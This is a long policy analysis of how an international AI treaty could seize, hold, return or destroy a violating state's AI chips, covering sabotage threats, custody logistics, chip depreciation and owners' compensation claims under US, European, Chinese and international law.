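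International inspectors would be better suited to observing the removal of chips than to doing it themselves. The IAEA has only around 275 inspectors for nuclear sites worldwide, and removing 10,000 accelerators once would occupy 120 people for more than two days. A treaty body could hire contractors for the heavy work, but neither they nor the inspectors could force their way into a locked site. UN inspectors did supervise the destruction of weapons equipment in Iraq, but that was after Iraq had lost a war.

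Customs officers can't reach chips that are already running, but they could stop a violator from replacing the chips it had lost. To hold a shipment, they need a legal reason. At the time of Lui's alleged exports, shipments to Malaysia and Singapore did not need American licences, and the paperwork looked valid when the servers left the United States. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that advanced chips would need a licence for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States, according to EconoTimes. A treaty could do more by requiring every member to hold chips bound for a violator. Chips could still reach the violator by direct routes, such as the one that 16 of the servers from Taiwan took.

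A data-centre operator could act fastest, because its staff are already in the building and know how to shut the machines down safely. Its willingness would depend on where it was based. In September 2025 Microsoft, an American company, disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after reports that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. By then, according to press reports, the unit had already moved its data elsewhere. A violator could likewise move a trained model before the operator acted. If the data centre were in the violator's territory, the violator could also order the local staff to keep the chips running, and arrest them if they refused.

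Foreign forces could overpower the guards but would struggle to carry the chips away. In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and removed about half a tonne of nuclear documents in one night. Ten thousand accelerators in their racks weigh almost 400 times as much. Even if the soldiers took only the trays, they would have to hold the building for most of a day and then get the chips out of the country. An invading army could manage this, but a raiding party would probably destroy the chips instead.

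Chips are much easier to take at sea. A navy could stop a ship carrying servers to the violator and direct it to a friendly port, if the ship's country of registration agreed. But smugglers can send servers by air, and a few cargo flights could carry thousands of chips.

In every peaceful case, then, the host government cooperates or at least does not interfere. Miotti's draft would require emergency plans for stopping a training run, and states could prepare by extending those plans to cover removing chips.

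### Sabotage and force against data centres

A state that can't take a rival's chips may still be able to stop them from working. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers have strong reasons to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for dominance through AI, because a rival that succeeded might be able to dictate terms to everyone else, and one that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone. The methods range from cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. They think sabotage is easy enough that the threat of it already deters such bids, a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction.

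They describe deterrence between rivals, with or without a treaty, but the methods are much the same as the Protective Actions in the MIRI draft. A cyberattack might delay a project by days or weeks, and its engineers would learn from it. An attack on a substation would leave the chips intact but could cut their power for longer, since a large replacement transformer can take two years or more to arrive. However, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators needs only about 17 megawatts, which mobile gas turbines could supply. A missile could destroy the chips, but not copies of a model stored elsewhere. All these methods require knowing where the chips are, so they would work best against the largest sites and worst against small hidden clusters.

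The main risk is escalation. A government whose data centre has just exploded can't be sure whether the attack is over or a war has begun. It might strike the attacker's data centres in return, and the United States, which has most of the world's large ones, would have the most to lose. To reduce the danger, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states make clear in advance which actions would bring which response, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. Scher and colleagues limit Protective Actions for the same reason.

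These measures could also have unwanted effects. Moving data centres away from cities would save lives in an attack, but also make an attack easier for a government to justify. If thresholds are clear, a violator knows what to avoid, but also how far it can safely go. Vague thresholds seem worse, though, because one state might attack over something the other thought was allowed.

It is also doubtful whether a state would carry out such a threat against a great power. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. China now has hundreds of nuclear warheads, so an American president would have even more reason to hesitate before attacking a hidden data centre there. The threat is more believable against a state without nuclear weapons, such as Iran,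 whose nuclear sites Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025.

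## Holding, returning or destroying the chips

A treaty body that gains control of a violator's chips can seal them in place, allow supervised use for approved work, move them elsewhere or destroy them. The relinquishment clause in the MIRI draft doesn't specify which, but Article V, which covers the chips of compliant states, contains many of the rules needed for custody.

Under Article V, each state has 120 days to put its covered clusters into facilities it has declared to the CTB. It also submits a register of the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections, and updates it at least every 90 days. To move chips, it must give 14 days' notice, get the CTB's approval and let inspectors watch, though it can report emergency moves afterwards. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach every site from at least one international airport within 12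 hours.

Private owners keep ownership of their chips. Large data centres can stay where they are, and the owner of a small cluster can keep using it remotely after it is moved, as cloud customers already do. A treaty body could therefore hold a violator's chips without taking ownership of them, although the owner might still claim compensation.

These intervals are too long for a state that has already cheated. Ten thousand H100s could complete about 12 prohibited runs of 10²⁴ FLOP during the 14 days' notice, and 77 between two updates of the register. The chips would have to stay off until they were moved, and inspectors would have to watch them continuously.

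### Three forms of custody

Sealing is the simplest form of custody. Inspectors would test some of the machines, record the serial numbers, cut the power and seal the racks. They would then leave cameras in the hall and a meter on its electricity supply. Chips that are off draw no power, so the meter could reveal as few as two running servers, which hold 16 chips. The cameras are meant to catch anyone bringing in a generator.

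The weakness of sealing is that the violator keeps the chips, as Iran kept its stored centrifuges. The violator's engineers could break the seals and might restart the machines within a day. A prohibited training run on 10,000 H100s would then take another 28 hours, so other states would have about two days to respond after the first alarm. Inspectors could gain time by removing the network switches that large training runs need and storing them abroad, but the violator might have spares.

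Having the chips work under supervision avoids wasting them. At the November 2026 rent of about $3.11 an hour, 10,000 H100s would earn up to $270 million a year. To keep this a penalty, the treaty body might use the income to pay for the inspections, or have the chips serve hospitals in other countries. Inspectors would have to check both that the chips were there and what they were computing, which Scher and colleagues think would at first require continuous physical access. This option would also let the violator take the chips back fastest, because they would already be running when it expelled the inspectors.

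Moving the chips makes them harder for the violator to recover. Inspectors would have to travel with them and repeat their tests at the new site, because someone could swap the hardware on the way. If the new site were in the same country, the violator could still seize it. Ten crews might need 56 hours to remove 10,000 accelerators and about as long to reinstall them, so moving them would add about five days.

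If the chips were in a third country, the violator could recover them only with that country's consent or by force. But the third country could use the chips itself, so the other states would need to inspect that country too, and would probably want the chips switched off. Many countries could store them, because switched-off racks need little more than a dry, guarded warehouse.

| Form of custody | What inspectors must check | Time for the violator to retake 10,000 H100s and finish a prohibited run |
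|---|---|---|
| Sealed and powered off in place | Identity of the chips, seals, cameras, electricity use | About 2 days |
| Approved work under supervision | All computing on the chips, and their connections | About 28 hours |
| Moved within the country | Both sites and the journey, then seals and power | About 6 days, plus transport |
| Moved to a third country | The same, and the host government's conduct | Depends on the host or on force |

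The times are rough estimates that assume the violator has a suitable building and enough electricity. Even so, the table shows why a treaty body that feared a quick breakout would prefer to send the chips abroad. A body that mainly wanted to end a dispute might accept seals, which are easier to remove afterwards.

### What the chips lose in value

Holding chips can penalize their owner even if every chip comes back undamaged. The longer the chips are held, the more income the owner loses, and the less the chips are worth as newer hardware comes out.

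Estimates of the second loss vary. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49% a year, which means it doubles every 1.7 years. That is faster than the 2.5-year doubling in its general overview. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of computing costs, fits a 30% annual fall in the price of a given amount of performance. If a chip's value simply followed the price of equal performance in new chips, it would keep these shares:

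| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years | 76% | 57% | 44% |
| Price of performance falls 30% a year | 70% | 49% | 34% |
| Performance per dollar grows 49% a year | 67% | 45% | 30% |

Real chips have not followed these curves closely. Epoch AI puts the price of a new H100 at $30,000 in 2023, and *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a second-hand price of $18,500 in March 2026. That is a loss of 38% in about three years, much less than the table predicts. Older chips lost a larger share of their value. Nvidia's A100 fell from $12,000 to $1,900 in just under six years, and the V100 from $10,000 to $60 in just under eight. Cao and colleagues found that chips lose value faster as they age, so an old chip would lose a larger share of its remaining value during two years in storage than a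 newer one would.

Rents have been even less predictable. The hourly rent for an H100 fell from a peak of over $8 to about $2.10 in December 2025, according to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025). It then rose to about $3.11 by late November 2026, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). An owner whose chip was seized in December 2025 and returned eleven months later could have rented it out for almost 50% more than when it was seized.

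SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the recovery to demand for AI agents and open models, and to expensive memory that delayed new servers. In September, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported rents of $3.28 for an H100 and $6.75 for the newer B200. A B200 performs about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations, so the H100 rented for slightly more per operation. The shortage may already be ending, as The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in late November.

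The effect of custody also depends on the chip's age. Fortune (2026) cites an analysis by Brightman in which an H100 makes a profit of $36,000 in its second year but loses over $4,400 in its fourth. If that is right, holding a chip would be a severe penalty in its second year but might save the owner money in its fourth. SemiAnalysis found some customers renewing H100 contracts through 2028, which suggests that the chips can stay useful for longer than this analysis implies.

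The owner of held chips usually loses more from missed income than from the chips' fall in value. If the 50,000 chips held for two years in the earlier example were H100s worth $18,500 each, and their price fell 30% a year, they would lose about $470 million in value. Renting them out over the same period could have brought in $1.8 billion at $2.10 per chip-hour, or $2.7 billion at $3.11, before electricity and other running costs.

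A treaty would change these figures. If it slowed the production of better chips, the ones in custody would keep more of their value. If it banned most large training runs, demand for chips could fall and the owner would lose less income. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger, so a treaty body should not set the length of custody by assuming that a chip loses a fixed amount of value each year.

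### When to give them back

If the aim were to restore compliance, a treaty body could return the chips once the violator had declared the hidden cluster, explained where its chips came from and let inspectors interview the staff. It might also wait until two consecutive registers matched the inspectors' own counts. This would take about six months, during which chips depreciating at 30% a year would lose roughly 16% of their value.

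A penalty meant as punishment would end on a fixed date, but one meant to remove capacity might never end, because the chips would become more dangerous as better algorithms let them train more capable models. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 10,000 chips returned after two years could do what 90,000 can do today, though they would be worth less money than when they were taken.

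The Council in the MIRI draft acts only by consensus, so what happens to the chips when it can't agree matters as much as the conditions for returning them. If returning the chips required a Council decision, the United States could keep China's chips in custody indefinitely by refusing to agree. If the chips were returned automatically unless the Council extended the term, China could veto the extension. Letting the CTB decide wouldn't help, because the veto covers its decisions too. The treaty would need an exception to the veto, perhaps letting the Director-General order the release once inspectors had confirmed every item on an agreed list.

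Returning the chips in stages would give the violator a continuing reason to cooperate. For example, it could get back 10,000 of its 50,000 chips after each of five accurate registers, so the full return would take about 15 months. Every batch would have to go to a monitored facility, as any other large cluster would.

Custody would also give engineers time to add the controls the chips lacked. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if authorities were already tracking them. A treaty body could then return the chips with a working licence system, which would make a later breach easier to stop. The owner might reasonably fear that someone had also added a backdoor, so its own engineers would need to watch the work.

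### Destroying the chips

Article V lets a state destroy chips only under supervision, by a method the CTB has approved. The CTB receives a destruction certificate, and nobody may salvage or resell parts without its permission. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the CTB certifies their destruction. According to a related version of the draft, on the If Anyone Builds It website, gathering chips in a few places would make them easier to destroy if a state persisted in violating the treaty. Scher and colleagues refer to disabling the chips in the same passage. They leave the method of destruction to an annex.

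Arms control offers several models for that annex. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union had to eliminate 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Each country destroyed its own missiles while the other's inspectors watched. Under the protocol reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, an inspector recorded the type and number of missiles just before each elimination and could look inside their canisters.

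In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie describes leading an American team to Kapustin Yar, a Soviet test site, in August 1988. The Soviet hosts had opened both ends of a missile's canister so the inspectors could measure the missile and confirm that it was an SS-20. American inspectors had witnessed the elimination of 1,846 Soviet missiles by 12 May 1991, according to a fact sheet on the Federation of American Scientists website. That is about 55 a month. The treaty let both countries remove and keep the nuclear warheads and guidance equipment before eliminating the missiles.

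START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, also left each owner to destroy its own weapons. The protocol posted by the Federation of American Scientists required the owner to eliminate mobile intercontinental missiles at designated facilities under inspection, after taking some preparatory steps. Satellites helped to verify the destruction of larger items. At an Arizona air base, American crews were assigned to cut up 365 B-52 bombers, and they left the pieces in the open for Russian satellites to see. The two sides completed their reductions in 2001, seven years after the treaty took effect.

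Destruction under the Chemical Weapons Convention took much longer. States with chemical weapons normally destroyed their own while inspectors from the treaty's organisation watched. The Convention took effect in 1997 and gave states ten years to finish, but the United States took until July 2023. By then states had destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. Scher and colleagues report that states also declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them.

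Syria was an exception because outsiders shipped its declared chemicals abroad during a civil war. The last of about 1,300 tonnes left by June 2014. The American ship Cape Ray neutralised 600 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals at sea in about six weeks. Destruction went quickly once the material was abroad, but it covered only what Syria had declared, and Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017.

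| Agreement | What states destroyed | Who did the work | Who watched | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 2,692 missiles | Each owner | Inspectors from the other country | 3 years |
| START I | Missiles, launchers and bombers above the limits | Each owner | Inspectors and satellites | 7 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 72,000 tonnes of agents, and most of 97 production facilities | Usually the owner | International inspectors | 26 years for the declared agents |

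Chips would be quicker to destroy than any of these because they are small and contain no explosives or nerve agents. If an industrial shredder took one accelerator board every 30 seconds, it could process 10,000 in three and a half days. Proving what went into the shredder would be harder. Inspectors could recognise an SS-20 by measuring it, but a working accelerator can look the same as a broken or counterfeit one.

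Inspectors would have to test some of the hardware for fakes and then keep all of it in sight until it was shredded. If 5% of the boards were fakes, testing 60 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% were fakes, inspectors would need to test about 300 for the same chance. Someone would also have to compare the serial numbers with the register to detect any boards that had never arrived.

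No treaty body is known to have published a procedure for verifiably destroying AI accelerators. The nearest model is the secure disposal of data-storage equipment. Commercial firms shred drives, record their serial numbers and issue certificates. The US National Security Agency requires solid-state devices that held classified data to be reduced to particles no larger than 2 millimetres.

Accelerators don't need such fine shredding, because the aim is to stop them from computing. The main processor in an H100 is almost 3 centimetres across, so cutting it into 2-centimetre pieces would ruin it. But the memory stacks beside it are only about a centimetre across, and some might survive. SemiAnalysis lists this type of memory among the parts in short supply, so inspectors would have to keep the debris from anyone who might reuse it. Blowing a chip's internal fuses would leave no debris, but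 the chip would look intact, so observers would have to trust an electrical test.

### What happens to the trained model

The main objection to all these measures is that the violator can keep the model it has already trained. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a small portable drive. A treaty body could order the violator to delete the model, but inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy.

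Running a model also takes far less computation than training it. As a rule of thumb, training a standard model with N adjustable numbers on D tokens (fragments of words) takes about 6 × N × D operations, and producing one new token takes about 2 × N. The 10²⁴ operations of a prohibited run would be enough for a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers to produce about seven trillion tokens.

Very old chips can still run large models. Cao and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter model on a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, which would cost about $22,000 to reproduce at March 2026 prices. They report that even 16 of the cards, which cost $960 without the rest of the machine, can produce roughly 190 tokens a second. The MIRI draft would count those 16 cards as only two H100-equivalents, so it would let anyone keep them outside a monitored facility. They use much more electricity per token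 than modern chips, but a government with a valuable model would probably accept that.

The violator could also rent chips abroad. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September 2026 study by the data company Ornn, puts the cost of running openly available models on rented hardware at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens when the hardware is fully used. At those prices, $1,000 buys about three to eight billion tokens. Models larger than those in the study would cost more, but taking custody of the violator's chips would have little effect unless foreign cloud companies also refused to serve it.

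More efficient algorithms could make up for lost training capacity too. Scher and colleagues' figure of a threefold yearly fall covers the computation needed for training. Including improvements that developers make to a model after its initial training, estimates reach about tenfold a year. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year and the violator keeps a share r of its chips, it regains its original effective capacity after

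t = ln(1 ÷ r) ÷ ln g years.

For the imaginary state with 510,000 H100-equivalents, this gives:

| Chips taken | Recovery at threefold a year | Recovery at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 255,000 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 494,000 | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |

A small penalty would therefore delay a training project by only a few weeks, although the owner would still lose the income. The effect of even a very large penalty might not last if a breakthrough made training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar advance would make up for a state losing 86% of its chips.

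The actual recovery may be smaller than these figures. The MIRI draft would restrict research into better algorithms, and a violator with few chips could run fewer experiments to find them. Other states would also benefit from any published improvements, so the violator would remain behind them. Taking its chips would still delay its next large model and make that model more expensive.

Custody can also limit how widely a violator uses a model it already has. Eight H100s can produce about 19,000 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model, according to Cao and colleagues' figures. If each copy produced 50 tokens a second, 510,000 H100s could run about 24 million copies at once, and the 16,000 left after the largest penalty could run about 770,000. Losing 97% of its copies would be a serious setback for a state that wanted AI workers throughout its economy, but the remaining copies would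 be more than enough for a cyberattack or a secret weapons project.

If a few copies of the model could cause a catastrophe, taking most of the violator's chips would not prevent one. Scher and colleagues therefore want to prevent anyone from training such a model. They acknowledge that once one existed, a treaty would have to control both the training and running of models, which would require more invasive measures than those in their draft.

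## What the owners of the chips could claim

An AI treaty would bind governments, but much of the penalty would fall on the companies that own, rent or finance the chips. Many of these companies could go to court, and the MIRI draft contains no terms on compensation.

An owner's claim would depend largely on its part in the breach. A company that knowingly trained a prohibited model could lose its chips without compensation, as a smuggler loses a boat. A cloud company whose customer lied about its work would have a much better claim, and so would a company whose chips the treaty body takes only to reduce the country's total capacity. The violating government may also own some of the chips, for example in a defence ministry's data centre. Property rights give a government little protection from a treaty it has signed, so any dispute about those chips would be between states.

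### Takings in the United States

The Takings Clause of the U.S. Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government use its power to take property to move American chips into monitored facilities. It could do this without the owners' consent, but it would have to pay them.

The leading case on the taking of movable property is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A farm programme required raisin growers to give the government part of their crop free of charge, 47% in 2002–03 and 30% the following year. Marvin and Laura Horne refused, and the government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of just over $200,000. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Hornes, holding that the government must pay when it takes movable property, just as it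 must when it takes land. It normally owes the market value at the time of the taking.

An order to load chips onto trucks would look much like the order to the raisin growers. Promising owners that they might get something back later wouldn't help the government. The raisin growers had a right to any net proceeds when the government sold their crop, and the Court held that this right could only reduce the compensation due. When the government takes property temporarily, it usually owes rent. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the army had taken over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and the Court held that the government owed the rental value and something for the customers the business had lost.

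The government may owe owners nothing for disabling their chips. The Court in *Horne* distinguished between taking property and restricting its use, and noted that owners of movable goods should expect that new rules might make those goods worthless. Judges assess restrictions on use case by case, looking at the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and owners often lose. A government could therefore owe the full value of chips it seized but little or nothing for identical chips whose operating licences it refused to renew. That would give it a reason to disable chips remotely even where removing them would be more secure. Owners would argue that permanently locking a chip amounts to taking it, and it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

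Monitoring could also lead to claims. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that a rule letting union organisers onto farms was a taking, but indicated that ordinary health and safety inspections could continue. Stationing inspectors beside a company's servers for years might count as either a taking or an ordinary inspection.

The US government does not always owe compensation for property it destroys in wartime. American soldiers blew up oil terminals in Manila in December 1941 to keep them from the advancing Japanese, and in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) the Supreme Court held that the government owed the oil companies nothing for the terminals. A government might argue that it had destroyed chips to avert a comparable danger. This argument would be more convincing for a cluster in the middle of a prohibited run than for chips that had been under seal for a year.

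Compensating the owners for a large removal would be very expensive. If the United States left the MIRI agreement, it would have to give up roughly 36 million H100-equivalents, worth about $670 billion at the second-hand price of an H100.

### Forfeiture and innocent owners

The government doesn't have to pay for property that it confiscates because someone used it in a crime. This rule can apply even if an owner knew nothing about the crime. Police in Detroit caught John Bennis with a prostitute in a car that he owned jointly with his wife, Tina, who didn't know what he was doing. Michigan confiscated the car, and in *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the state owed her nothing for her share.

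The Court relied on earlier cases in which owners had lost property because of what the people renting it did. In *Dobbins's Distillery v. United States* (1878), the tenant had evaded alcohol taxes. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), a leasing company lost a yacht on which, according to the dissent, police had found one marijuana cigarette. A cloud company that rents chips to a violator is in much the same position as the yacht company.

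Congress has since softened the rule for federal civil forfeitures. Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code, owners keep their interest if they prove they didn't know about the illegal use, or that they did everything reasonable to stop it once they found out. For a cloud company, reasonable steps might mean suspending the customer and calling the authorities. The defence also covers tenants, mortgage lenders and holders of recorded security interests, but not ordinary unsecured creditors.

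Nobody can use the defence to keep property that is illegal to possess. If Congress enforced a treaty by making it a crime to possess an undeclared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, a bank with a mortgage on a hidden cluster might lose its security even if the borrower had deceived it. Congress could avoid this by writing an exception for lenders and owners who report a cluster promptly.

Forfeiture procedure doesn't have to slow enforcement, because most of it comes after the seizure. The government generally has 60 days to notify the people affected. If one of them files a claim, the government has another 90 days to go to court or return the property, and by then the chips would have been off for months.

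### The chemical weapons law as a model

The United States has already decided who pays when chemical weapons inspectors damage or take private property. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets foreign inspectors into American chemical plants, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to implement it. Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code, owners can sue the United States for a taking by an inspector or by an American official acting under the Convention, and the government can't claim sovereign immunity. Owners must give a year's notice before suing, and during that year the government seeks redress through diplomacy.

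An AI treaty could copy this arrangement, so that a company would know whom to sue. A claim against the treaty body would probably fail, because international organisations usually have immunity. American courts, for example, dismissed a case by Haitian cholera victims against the United Nations, although its peacekeepers had very probably brought the disease to Haiti.

The 1998 law also allows the US government to recover the money by suing a foreign state that directed an inspector's actions and refuses to reimburse it. Foreign inspectors whose conduct made the United States liable face sanctions for at least ten years. That may be tolerable when the main risk is a stolen trade secret, but inspectors who could be sanctioned for removing $200 million worth of chips on the treaty body's orders would have good reason to quit. An AI treaty would therefore have to protect people who follow lawful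 instructions.

The criminal provisions of the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, 1998) require people convicted of a chemical weapons offence to forfeit property connected with it. The owner or possessor of seized property must pay for its seizure, storage and destruction. The Act allows a defence if the property has a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose.

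This defence would be much harder to apply to chips. An owner would struggle to give a lawful reason for holding a tonne of nerve agent, but 10,000 accelerators could serve a chatbot as easily as they could train a prohibited model. A law on chips would therefore have to depend on what the owner declared and what the chips computed. It should also be clearer about who pays for the removal, because under wording like that of the 1998 law, a cloud company deceived by its customer might have to pay to have its own servers taken away.

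### Europe

Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects possessions, but less firmly than the American Takings Clause. A state may take someone's property in the public interest, under conditions set by law, and judges normally expect it to pay a reasonable amount. To serve the general interest, it may also control how people use their property, often without paying them.

An innocent company can lose most of its lease when a government impounds the leased property. In 1992 Bosphorus Airways, a Turkish charter company, leased two aircraft from the Yugoslav national airline for four years. It paid $1 million for each on delivery and $150,000 a month in rent. The following year, Ireland impounded one under United Nations sanctions against Yugoslavia while it was in Dublin for maintenance. The EU's highest court accepted that Bosphorus had acted in complete good faith, but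 held that the sanctions still applied. Bosphorus lost about three years of its lease. When the sanctions eased, Ireland returned the aircraft to the Yugoslav airline.

In its *Grand Chamber judgment Bosphorus Airways v. Ireland 30.06.05* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation, because Ireland had controlled the use of the aircraft under EU rules and the protection Bosphorus received through the courts was not "manifestly deficient". On this reasoning, an AI company in Europe could lose most of a chip lease without compensation because of another government's actions, and that government might eventually recover the chips.

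But owners in Europe have a right to be heard. The United Nations listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of al-Qaeda in 2001, and the EU froze his assets without showing him the evidence. In *Kadi and Al Barakaat v. Council* (2008), the EU's highest court annulled the freeze against him, even though it carried out a Security Council decision. The court left the freeze in place for up to three months to let the EU correct the procedure. It also accepted that the EU need not warn people before first freezing their assets, since they could move the money.

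Under an interim order to stop computing, officials could likewise switch off the chips first and give the owner reasons and a hearing soon afterwards. A treaty body that never held a hearing would risk losing in court. In *Al-Dulimi v. Switzerland* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland, which had moved to confiscate assets under a Security Council resolution without letting its courts properly examine the owner's objections. The MIRI draft provides for talks between governments but gives private owners no hearing.

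### China

Chinese law also requires compensation. Article 13 of the constitution lets the state expropriate or requisition private property in the public interest, according to law and with compensation. The Civil Code lets the state requisition movable property in an emergency, such as a disaster or an epidemic. The state must return the property after use, and pay for the requisition and for anything damaged or lost. The Foreign Investment Law requires timely, fair and reasonable compensation if the state expropriates foreign investors' investments in special circumstances.

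These rules may not cover a treaty penalty, because the Civil Code describes emergencies in which the state needs to use the property, while a treaty body may want the chips switched off. China could pass a special law, as it would probably have to for the treaty as a whole.

Owners might also struggle to enforce their rights. Companies can challenge requisition decisions under the Administrative Litigation Law, but the courts do not hear cases about acts of state in defence or foreign affairs. An order to surrender chips to an international body could easily fall under that exclusion. The owner would then receive only what the government chose to pay. State-owned companies would be even less able to object.

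If the owner is guilty, Chinese criminal law allows the state to confiscate property used in the crime without compensation. The provision refers to the offender's own property, which should protect a cloud company that didn't know its customer was breaking the law.

### Claims between states

Foreign owners may also be able to bring claims under investment treaties. Governments have signed more than two thousand of these, and many let a foreign company take the host government to arbitration. The treaties typically allow expropriation only for a public purpose, without discrimination, after due process and with prompt payment of the market value. The United States and China have no such treaty, so an American company with chips in China could use one only if it had invested through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with China.

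Investment treaties usually cover what the host state does on its own territory. If the violator's police surrendered a foreign company's chips to the AI treaty body, the company could bring a claim against the violator. If another country's agents sabotaged the chips, the company probably couldn't use an investment treaty against that country.

Many investment treaties make an exception for national security, but the wording affects how much a state can decide for itself. The American model treaty excuses measures that a state "considers necessary" for its essential security or for international peace. Other treaties give arbitrators more room to judge whether a measure was necessary. India cancelled a lease of satellite frequencies in 2011, saying that it needed them for defence and other purposes. In *CC/Devas v. India* (2016), a tribunal accepted the security argument for 60% of the frequencies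 and treated the loss of the other 40% as expropriation. It later awarded the investors about $111 million. A tribunal might divide a chip penalty in the same way, excusing the removal of as many chips as security required and ordering payment for the rest.

If the violator owns chips abroad, state immunity may protect them. Courts generally can't seize a foreign state's property that serves a public purpose, such as a warship or an embassy's bank account. In October 2012 Ghana detained an Argentine naval training ship at the request of a hedge fund that Argentina owed money to, and an international tribunal ordered the ship's release that December. Chips that a foreign army uses would probably have similar protection, while chips that a state rents out commercially might not. A treaty could remove the doubt by having every member waive immunity for its AI hardware in advance.

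Without such a waiver, other states might defend a seizure as a countermeasure. This is an act that would normally break an obligation to another state, but which the law permits in response to that state's own breach. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001:

- The aim must be to make the state comply with its obligations, and punishment is not a valid aim.
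- The measure must be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach.
- As far as possible, it must be reversible, and it must end once the state complies.
- It may not involve the use of force.

These conditions fit disabling and custody much better than destruction. They would also make it hard to take nearly all of a country's chips. After Hungary abandoned a joint dam project, Czechoslovakia diverted 80% to 90% of the Danube's water on their shared border. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the International Court of Justice held that this was disproportionate. Taking 494,000 of the imaginary state's chips because it had hidden 10,000 would invite the same objection. Supporters could reply that the gravity of the breach also counts, and that few breaches could be more serious than an attempt to build superintelligence.

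If a violator had already agreed in the treaty to give up its chips, taking them would enforce that obligation, and other states would need to rely on countermeasures only for steps the treaty didn't cover. But the violator's consent would not cancel any rights held by private owners from countries outside the treaty.

### The frozen Russian reserves

The dispute over Russia's central bank reserves shows how much freezing an asset can differ from confiscating it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments blocked roughly $300 billion of the reserves, which Russia still owns but can't use. Most of the European share is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments.

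Governments have been willing to take the profits from frozen assets. An October report, Коммерсантъ's *Euroclear в 2026 году получил доход €3,6 млрд от замороженных активов России* (2026), put Euroclear's income from investing the Russian assets at €3.6 billion so far in 2026, 6% less than in the same period of 2025. Since 2024 the EU has sent most of the windfall profits to Ukraine, arguing that they do not belong to Russia.

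The EU has not confiscated the reserves themselves. In December 2025 it made the freeze indefinite, but its leaders couldn't agree on a loan to Ukraine backed by the assets and decided to borrow €90 billion instead. Belgium feared that it would have to repay Russia if a court later ruled against the plan. *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure* (Blackburn, 2026) describes an August letter that revived the idea while accepting that it must not put undue financial risk on any one member state. In November Euroclear's chief executive warned that handing over the assets could bankrupt the company. The assets amount to about €185 billion, more than 80% of its balance sheet, according to *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ* (Москва 24, 2026).

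Even the freeze has led to litigation. Russia's central bank is trying to recover about €200 billion from Euroclear. In September 2026 it challenged an EU regulation that hinders the claim, according to Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026). The regulation dates from July and allows Russian parties to be barred from seeking recognition of Russian court rulings, according to Профиль's *ЦБ оспорил в суде ЕС ограничения на признание решений российских судов* (2026). In a separate case, Belgium's Council of State annulled a refusal to release a Russian bank's assets because the wrong authority had made the decision.

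A country that stored a violator's chips would face some of the same risks as Belgium. The violator could sue it, seize its companies' property in retaliation, or demand damages if the chips came back broken. Few countries would volunteer unless the other members promised to share the cost.

For chips, however, the difference between freezing and confiscating shrinks with time. Russia could in principle get back roughly the sum it lost access to in 2022. Chips stored for the same four years and nine months, losing 30% of their value each year, would be worth less than a fifth of what they were at the start.

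### A mortgaged and leased cluster

Suppose a foreign cloud company owns 10,000 H100s in a state that breaks the treaty. The chips and their servers are worth $250 million and could earn $100 million a year at market rents, after running costs. An AI developer has leased them for the next two years at $20 million a year below the market rate. The company owes a bank $150 million at 10% interest, secured by the hardware.

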